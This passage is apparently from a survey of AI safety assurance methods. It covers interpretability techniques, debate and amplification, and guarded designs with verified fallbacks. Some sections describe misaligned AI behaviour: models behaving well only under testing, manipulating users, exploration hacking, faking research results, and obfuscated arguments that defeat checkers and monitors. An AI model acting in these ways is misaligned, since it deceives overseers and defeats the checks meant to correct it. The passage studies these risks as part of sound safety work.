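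Olah warns that looking directly for deception and ignoring everything else in the network makes it easy to find false support for a plausible guess. For example, a researcher might train a simple classifier to recognise dogs' heads from a layer's activations and conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector. But the layer might contain only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. Olah therefore wants to start from small pieces whose workings people can verify. He calls the complete list of features a "north star" for his team's research, but thinks there is a significant chance it won't work.

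### Three features in two dimensions

A network's parts would be easy to list if every neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons in vision networks respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a curve, but others respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most researchers who study such neurons have since looked for better units than single neurons, although a dispute over this reopened in 2026.

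Superposition would explain the mixture. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of available directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore store far more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a reading of one feature also picks up some of the others, an effect called interference.

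*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features share a two-dimensional space. Their directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ are arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. To store the features, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it measures how far the total extends along that feature's arrow. A feature with strength 1 lowers the reading of each of the other two by ½. The network then replaces any negative reading with zero. The table shows the readings for some example strengths.

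| Strengths of the three features | Raw readings | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a single feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, the stronger one can hide the weaker. When all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the stored total is the same as when no feature is active, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs with an active feature have more than one.

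Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

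Networks can also compute with overlapping features. A simple network needs two neurons to calculate the absolute value of a number exactly, one for positive inputs and one for negative. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons, enough to do this for 20 numbers, on inputs of 100 numbers. When most of the numbers in each input were zero, the networks approximated the absolute values of more than 20 by sharing neurons between them. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, researchers could try to reconstruct the larger network and inspect that instead.

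### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder attempts this reconstruction for one set of activations at a time. It is a small second network that researchers train on activations from the model. For an activation vector x, it computes a strength fᵢ(x), zero or positive, for each entry in a large dictionary of directions dᵢ, and then rebuilds the activations as a sum:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ,

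where b is a constant vector. In a common version, training adjusts the strengths and directions to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active features. Researchers choose λ to set the penalty's weight. They also keep the directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

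The three arrows show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so 2w₁ and 3w₁ + w₂ + w₃ are the same point. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but their strengths total 2 and 5 respectively, so the penalty is lower for the description with a single active feature. The penalty also slightly distorts the strengths. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs a strength of 1.9 instead of 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoids this trade-off by fixing the number of features that may be active at once.

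Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model and, by Anthropic's account, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on leading commercial models, at high cost and usually on one layer at a time.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A list of features at one layer doesn't show how the model uses them, so researchers need circuits that run from the prompt to the output. Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain most of the neurons and process the information at each position. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for all the MLPs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse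 autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances accuracy against a sparsity penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues built transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with its largest transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next word fragment as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

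Half is too few to explain the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues make a separate, corrected version for each prompt they study. They measure the difference between each MLP's true output on the prompt and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, at their values from the original model on that prompt. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, because the error terms correct every difference in the MLP outputs.

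With attention frozen, a source feature with activation a that connects to a target feature with weight w contributes a × w to the target's input. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt. It starts from the words of the prompt and the error terms, and ends at the possible outputs.

In their main example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter, then through features that promote the output "DAG". Other features represent being partway through an acronym. The word National has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns.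 Their method doesn't explain attention patterns, so it shows what information moves between words but not why the model moves it.

The error terms leave another gap. Suppose the "say DAG" features receive a total input of 10, with 7 from the letter features and 3 from an error term (these numbers are invented). An error term has no incoming connections, so a researcher can't trace the 3 any further back. It could be noise, or it could come from a mechanism that the transcoder missed.

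Complete graphs are also too large to read, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces how much of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. To check whether a graph describes the original model, they alter features inside that model and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the changes generally match the predictions, with some deviations.

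### Dividing the weights

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders explain a model in terms of a new network added to it. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this explains the computation more directly, because the weights carry it out, and that it should also make precise edits easier.

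The weights between two layers form a matrix. The method writes each matrix W as a sum of simpler ones plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix whose output lies along one direction, u, and is proportional to how far the input extends along another, v. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two rank-one matrices, the first with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the second with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These parts are not apparent from the original matrix's entries, none of which is zero. On the input (1, 1), only the first part contributes to the output, and on the input (1, −1), only the second does. If the layer only ever received these two inputs, the matrix would contain two mechanisms that never operate together.

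The same matrix has many other rank-one splits. Splitting it by columns, for instance, would make both inputs need both parts. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues therefore looks for a split in which each input needs as few parts as possible. For every input, a helper network assigns each part a causal importance *g*, which ranges from 0 for a part that should be removable without affecting the output to 1 for a part that should be necessary.

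Training enforces this by multiplying each part by a number *m* between its *g* and 1, and penalising any change in the model's output. Unimportant parts must therefore be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. A test that only removed them all together would miss parts that cancel out. If one part adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the quantity by 5, which shows that the model is using both. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most.

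Bushnaq and colleagues need the strict test so that explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of the model. They describe a fake decomposition with a made-up part for every training example, where each part reproduces the model's output on its own example and counts as unimportant on all the others. This decomposition would match every output, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model works. It fails the strict test because the parts interfere with one another's examples. If a decomposition passes, researchers can take the parts that matter for one input, add those that matter for another, and still get approximately the right output on both.

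Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert words to activations and back, into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these did anything, and on average the model needed 205 of them, or about 2%, to process each word fragment. Many had recognisable roles. One pair in an attention layer, for example, detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". Subcomponents in attention layers typically spanned several attention heads, the units into which designers divide such layers, so the learned parts didn't follow the designed boundaries. As a demonstration, they edited a single subcomponent by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts.

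Their decomposition doesn't fully pass its own strict test, since a long enough search still finds ways of removing supposedly unimportant parts that wreck the output. They also haven't explained how the subcomponents interact through the neurons' nonlinear activation functions, so they call their account of the computation incomplete.

### What the methods take for granted

All these methods express something complicated as a sum, choose one sum from the many possible, and leave something out. Each step involves an assumption.

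| Method | What it adds up | How it chooses the parts | What happens to the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Feature directions, to rebuild activations | Low total strength of active features | It stays as reconstruction error |
| Attribution graph | Contributions of earlier features to later ones, on one prompt | Sparse features that predict the MLPs' outputs | It enters the graph as error terms with no inputs |
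| Parameter decomposition | Rank-one matrices, to rebuild weights | As few necessary parts per input as possible | It goes into Δ, which should always be removable |

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions and combine by addition. In word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, researchers found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that linear representations suit networks because most of a network's computation is multiplying and adding, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if that feature is a direction. Google DeepMind's safety researchers distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which concepts correspond to directions, from a strong form, in which every activation is a sum of a few such directions. A sparse autoencoder can find everything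 a network represents only if the strong form is true. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports a fair amount of evidence for the linear representation hypothesis but does not treat it as proven.

Parameter decomposition relies less on this hypothesis, because any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. It assumes instead that the network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they take this for granted and that a network without this property couldn't be divided into separable functional units.

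Choosing a set of parts assumes that one set is better than the others. Elhage and colleagues note that "cat" and "car" seem to be real features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. But each pair can be calculated from the other, so arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either. They suggest defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. In practice, researchers use sparsity to choose. That is reasonable if the world consists of many things that each appear rarely, as cats and cars do. It is less clearly reasonable for a disposition such as honesty, which might affect almost everything a model writes. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a part is.

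The remainder is the most serious problem for a safety argument. Training minimises average error, so a mechanism that operates on one prompt in a million contributes almost nothing to the loss, and a method could miss it while scoring very well. Yet the full list of features was supposed to expose exactly this kind of rare misbehaviour. Shah and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's error can include concepts that its dictionary had no room for, and they consider it vital to fix such errors or bound their effects before drawing high-confidence conclusions. Parameter decomposition does better in principle, because its training penalises any remainder whose removal changes the output, but that training covers only a sample of inputs and removals.

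### What success would add to a safety argument

Shah and colleagues wrote their account for Google DeepMind as part of a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They expect behavioural tests to be inconclusive for such a system, because a misaligned model might deliberately behave well during tests. The computation behind honest behaviour should still differ from that behind a pretence of honesty. If researchers could recognise the difference, they could decide whether to deploy a model based on what they find inside it, or use interpretability as the standard for judging whether an alignment method has worked.

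In the corresponding safety case, developers would understand the finished model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe without checking every input. This would be the strongest available form of what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, since it wouldn't depend on how the model had behaved in tests. By the standards of Assurance 2.0, the developers would also have to support difficult side-claims, showing that their list of features is complete, that they have interpreted each feature correctly, and that no combination of harmless features is dangerous.

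The features that matter most may be especially hard to interpret correctly. Shah and colleagues expect an advanced chatbot to have many concepts about how its words affect a user's beliefs. Both a good teacher and a manipulator need such concepts. To tell whether the chatbot is using them to teach or to manipulate, researchers may have to trace the algorithm that uses them, which is harder than finding them.

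In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged that interpretability "currently seems very far from achieving the level of confidence required" for this use. They said sparse autoencoders and similar methods give low confidence, and circuit analysis with causal tests gives medium confidence. They called complete inspection of features exciting but "likely unachievable with current techniques". They thought that analyzing a model's weights could give a lot of confidence, but nobody had yet done it beyond toy language models. Bushnaq and colleagues have since taken a step in that direction, with a model more than a thousand times smaller than the largest ones of 2022.

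Lower confidence is enough for other purposes. Shah and colleagues list several, such as investigating why a model misbehaved, guiding people who search for harmful failures, and running monitors that use little compute and pass suspicious outputs to slower, more reliable ones. A partial list of features can help with all of these. For example, a monitor that catches some deception is useful even if it misses the rest. The leading laboratories have since moved towards such goals.

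## The case for dividing the task instead of the model

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed ways to supervise a model without looking inside it. Their proposals rely on dividing the work, which people can often do even when they can't divide whoever produced it. An auditor who doesn't know how an accountant's brain is organised can still pick an entry in the accounts and ask for the receipt.

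If people can divide a task into pieces small enough to judge, they can reward good work during training even when the whole task is too hard for them to assess. Dividing the task doesn't restrict the network's design, so developers wouldn't have to choose a weaker design to get a safer one.

### Fifteen minutes at a time

Factored cognition is the idea that people can break sophisticated thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought, a research non-profit, explains it in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question, but can hand out 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, the two layers together do about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a year of full-time work, but nobody spends more than 15 minutes on the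 problem or needs to see all of it.

A crowd that grows a hundredfold with each layer soon becomes unaffordable. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model to imitate the crowd's answers instead. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. Dividing: a human expert takes a question and writes subquestions that would help to answer it.
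2. Answering: copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. Combining: the expert uses these answers to answer the original question.
4. Training: the model learns to give the expert's final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

The improved model answers subquestions in the next round, so the expert can take on harder questions. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert divides questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

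Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy tasks. In one, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and the model has to predict where a given item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The expert can look up the effect of a single shuffle. To find the effect of 40, it queries the model for the item's position after 20, and then for where an item in that position goes after 20 more. At first the model answers at random, but the expert can work out two or three shuffles from look-ups alone, and the model learns those answers. With the model's help, the expert can then handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

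The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide each task, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. But the "expert" giving the demonstrations was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

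The case for dividing real tasks rests on an analogy with human organisations, which often achieve far more than any individual member. To compare two designs for a public transport system, a person could ask separate copies of the model about usefulness, cost and risks, and divide cost further into construction, maintenance and disruption. The division needn't be efficient, because a single copy can still learn from ten copies that together do only slightly better than it does.

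Christiano and colleagues discard the division once training is over. The finished model answers in one go and may use a method very different from the expert's. They consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But amplification then produces another monolithic network. There may be no intermediate steps to check, so developers' confidence in its answers has to come from how they trained it.

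Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to evaluating work. A reward model is a network that learns from people's feedback to score another model's behaviour, and those scores serve as the reward in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each trained agent help people evaluate the next, more capable one. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, a user might rely on an earlier agent to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Together, these assessments have to cover every aspect of the novel, because the new agent could do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

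### One path through 100,000 claims

Amplification depends on someone asking the right subquestions, whereas debate gives a second model an incentive to find the weak points in the first model's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and the winner is rewarded at the loser's expense. After training, developers can ask for an answer without running the debate. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

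Suppose a model called Alice has written a program of 100,000 lines and claims that it never writes a password to its log file. The program has ten components, each with ten modules, each with ten files, each with ten functions of ten lines. A judge who spent a minute on each line would need about ten months of full-time work. In a debate, Alice supports her claim with ten subclaims, one per component. A second model, Bob, disputes one of them. Alice divides that subclaim into ten more, and the two repeat the process until they reach a single line.

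| Round | Claims at this level of the full tree | The subclaim Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Component 7 never logs a password |
| 2 | 100 | Module 2 of that component never does |
| 3 | 1,000 | File 9 of that module never does |
| 4 | 10,000 | Function 4 of that file never does |
| 5 | 100,000 | Line 3 of that function doesn't |

Alice has stated 50 subclaims, Bob has made five choices, and the judge reads one line. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one of its ten subclaims must be false, and the same holds for each false subclaim below it. So if Bob can recognise the false subclaim each time, he will always reach a bad line and win. If the original claim is true, every path ends at a harmless line, and Bob loses whatever he chooses. Training that rewards winning should therefore favour honesty.

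The judge's work falls from ten months to a minute only because Bob knows where to look. If only one line is bad and he chooses a line at random, he will find it about once in 100,000 debates.

The division also has to be sound. One line might copy the password into a variable called "temp", and another might write "temp" to the log. Each line looks harmless by itself, so all ten subclaims can seem true while the claim above them is false. This is a failure of composability, and Bob would have to attack the division rather than a subclaim.

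Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, using pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a judge network to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, and with six random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole picture then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the pictures, but on only 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name its false digit in advance. The difference is good evidence for making debaters commit to an answer. But the programs couldn't misreport a pixel and didn't have to divide a claim, so the experiment tested only a small part of the proposal.

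### What perfect debaters could settle

The theoretical case for debate is stronger, but it assumes idealised debaters and an idealised judge. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, such a judge can solve only the problems in a class called P. If one model offers a solution for the judge to check, the two can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With two opposing models and a polynomial number of turns, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

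For a question q, Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can answer with x₂, and so on until the judge decides in her favour. Every problem in PSPACE has this form for some polynomial-time judge.

Counting prime numbers is an example. It is easy to check whether one number is prime, but a judge can't check every number below some very large limit. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. Asked how many are in each half, she says four and three. Bob disputes the second count, because only 11 and 13 are prime between 9 and 16. Alice then claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the first count. She claims one in 9–10 and one in 11–12, and he again disputes the first. Finally she claims that 9 is prime, and the judge finds that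 it is 3 × 3. Each round halves the range, so even a limit of 100 digits takes only about 330 rounds. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and test one number.

The judge can manage with even less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a million simple steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to locate Bob's step and 3 to check it. The paper shows that for any problem debate can efficiently settle, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.

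These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They use the analogy to argue that, in principle, human supervision need not limit what a model can learn to do.

The theorem also leaves open whether training would find the winning strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that must learn from verdicts how the judge decides. They constructed cases in which opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. In other cases, a learner would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but if the judge errs *k* times, the number of mistakes grows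 at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. These are worst cases, and typical tasks may be easier. Still, they show that a winning honest strategy can exist without being learnable in this way.

### From good answers to safe conduct

A model might also answer honestly throughout training and then do harm in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rule this out. Its example is an AI agent, somewhat better than people at AI research, running in a data centre with no outside connection. In perhaps 12 hours, the agent does work that would take a person a week or two and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The main example of harm is sabotage, such as faking results. The safety case has four main claims, and each depends on something that debate doesn't provide.

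| Claim | Main support | What debate doesn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement | Evidence that the model isn't holding back good moves |
| A model that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers | A proof that debate approximates judging the full tree of arguments | Judges without systematic errors, and arguments that survive small errors |
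| The error rate stays low during use | Debates about the model's work, with regular retraining | The continued training |
| A model with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm | Serious harm would take many bad actions | A setting in which that is true |

The claim about training can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strong moves so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might never use the one counterargument that exposes a trick, so Alice would keep winning with that trick. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap. They strongly expect the solution to need new methods for looking inside the model. If so, this approach to safety depends on at least some of the interpretability that dividing the task was meant to make unnecessary.

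To support the claim about wrong answers, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process too long to carry out, which would involve writing out every argument and counterargument and having a judge assess every endpoint. For Alice's program, this would mean reading all 100,000 lines. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, and that the process gives true answers. The judges, or the models that imitate them, therefore mustn't share a bias towards wrong answers. The arguments must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion. In the form of debate that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, an unstable question gets no answer, so instability would make the model less useful but not less safe.

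A low error rate is enough for safety only if serious damage would take many errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run consists of 10,000 actions, at most 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage would take 100 bad actions. The agent can then take at most 10 bad actions, which is too few. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, so the calculation covers deliberate sabotage as well as accidents. But the limit has to hold for each run. Over 100 runs, the same rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent that concentrated them in one run could carry out the sabotage. The argument also fails wherever a single action could cause the harm, which is why Buhl and colleagues restrict it to low-stakes settings.

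They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Researchers have since tested parts of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, examines whether a critic helps a weak judge check a stronger model's answer, but doesn't test the full safety case.

### What has to be true of the task

All these methods assume that a good division exists and that someone can find it. A student who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook uses concepts that took weeks to learn, and it isn't obvious how a hundred people with 15 minutes each could solve the same problem. Buhl and colleagues have a similar worry about AI research, where good judgement may come from long experience that researchers can't turn into a chain of reasons. A false claim may also divide into subclaims that each look true, for instance if Alice changes the meaning of a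 word from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only one subclaim won't notice the change.

A person must also be able to judge the pieces. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to a single inference full of unfamiliar terms. The judge may still be able to check its logic, just as anyone can accept that if all blorks are unique and this is a blork, then it is unique. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they don't claim to have settled whether people could do it reliably. People also tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues review, debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the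 benefit didn't carry over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information.

Finally, an honest debater must be able to locate the flaw in a false argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that the 2018 theorem requires Bob to identify the false one among Alice's subclaims, and this can be much harder than writing them was for Alice. Debaters with unlimited computing power can always find it, but real ones may face an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither the judge nor the opponent can find. Prover-estimator debate, the form Buhl and colleagues have in mind, is meant to prevent such arguments from winning.

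Li and colleagues instead let Bob choose partly at random, and make Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to single errors. Suppose she says most of the sound papers on a topic support her claim. If she counts two-thirds of the papers as supporting it and the true share is no more than half, at least a quarter of those she counts must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she counts only 50 of 99, one bad paper could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

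With a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, Bob would catch a false claim in at least one of about every 1,000 debates, compared with one in 100,000 for Alice's program. The rate for the program is so low because a single line can make her claim false. A single exception would also falsify the claim that a model never deliberately deceives its users, so random checks help little, and Bob has to know where the exception is.

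## The case for building systems that have checkable parts

Engineers can limit what a network is able to do on any input, including inputs nobody has thought of, instead of searching for the one input on which it misbehaves. To do this, they supply the parts the network lacks, either by adding components around it or by training it so that separate parts form inside it.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that developers should rely on a system's neural network as little as possible and add a guard, a simpler component that engineers check separately and that limits what the network can do. They argue that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. A catastrophic failure of an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know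 nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failing. Testing to the airliner standard would therefore take roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

Aircraft makers need far fewer failure-free hours because they understand their designs. If that understanding makes them 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction about the next 10*n* hours. Nobody understands a large network well enough to start with that confidence, but a guard can be simple enough to understand that well.

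### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known guarded design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting is an easy case. Suppose a company wants to use a very fast sorting program that nobody has verified. A short program checks that the output contains the same items as the input, in the right order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

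A vehicle is harder to guard because nobody can undo a bad movement. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover the vehicle, so engineers must work out a safe region and a margin inside its edge. For an unmanned aircraft, the region might be a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft gets too close to the boundary. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have applied the Simplex pattern to flight control and spacecraft.

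### Proving a braking system safe around a network

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give a rule for proving that a system with a network in it is safe. They write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software that uses its output, and W is a model of the physical world. Φ is the safety property that the whole system should have. Engineers choose a requirement ψ for the network alone and prove two things:

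1. ψ(N), which means that the network meets the requirement.
2. For every f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))), which means that any component meeting the requirement would make the whole system safe.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a network as one of the components. In an invented example, a car with a braking controller approaches a stationary obstacle at no more than 30 metres per second. Every tenth of a second, N receives the speed *v* and a distance reading *r*, accurate to within a metre, and outputs a number. S brakes fully if the number is above 0.5 and otherwise never speeds the car up. In W, full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so the car needs *v*²/16 metres to stop. Φ is that the car never hits the obstacle.

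A suitable ψ is that the output is above 0.5 whenever *r* ≤ *v*²/16 + 4. Of the extra 4 metres, 3 cover the distance the car can travel before the next reading, and 1 covers the sensor's error. At 20 metres per second the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the network must signal braking at any reading of 29 metres or less.

The second proof tracks the car's spare distance, which is its true distance from the obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop. Suppose this starts above zero. When it is 3 metres or less, ψ makes the car brake fully, which shrinks both distances by the same amount and leaves the spare distance unchanged. When it is more than 3 metres, the car can't use it all up before the next reading. The spare distance therefore never reaches zero, and the car never hits the obstacle.

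This argument doesn't use the network's weights. Engineers establish ψ(N) separately, with a solver that covers every possible pair of speed and reading instead of a sample. If they retrain the network, they repeat only that step. But the result depends on W being accurate. On a wet road where full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, and the proof no longer applies.

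The solver can be replaced by a guard, a few lines of ordinary code that brake fully whenever *r* ≤ *v*²/16 + 4. The network and the guard together then satisfy ψ whatever the network outputs.

Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a car, steered by a neural network, that must stay on the road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. Their specification for the network, ψ, requires the steering output to stay within 1.25 of a simple formula in the last two readings. They proved in four theorem provers that if the network satisfies ψ, the car stays on the road for as long as it drives. In one of those provers, they did the same for a medical device with a neural controller. They could write these specifications because both networks handle only a few measured quantities. Nobody can write one for a network that has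 to recognise pedestrians.

### When the guard can be wrong

Many guards have to estimate whether an action is safe, and their error rates can be misleading. Suppose a guard wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions. If a planner offers ten dangerous actions in turn until the guard accepts one, and the guard's errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through 40% of the time, rising to 92% with fifty attempts. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, point out that developers routinely run AI systems this way, by letting them retry or by generating several candidates and choosing one.

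Their remedy is for the guard to approve a set of actions and for engineers to limit the chance that the set contains any dangerous action. The network can then choose any action in the set. Wan and colleagues prove that the resulting limit on accidents holds for every possible network, even if someone swaps the network during operation, provided that the network cannot bypass the guard and the fallback works as designed.

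They also prove a limit on all such guards. Suppose two situations call for different actions, and let δ measure how well the sensors can tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If α is the chance that the approved set contains a dangerous action, and β is the chance that the guard fails to allow the useful one, then α + β + δ ≥ 1. If a rock and a paper bag look identical in fog, δ is 0, so a guard that makes a dangerous mistake at most 1% of the time must stop the car for the bag at least 99% of the time. Better sensors can loosen this limit by raising δ, which better proofs can't do.

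### Combining proofs with tests

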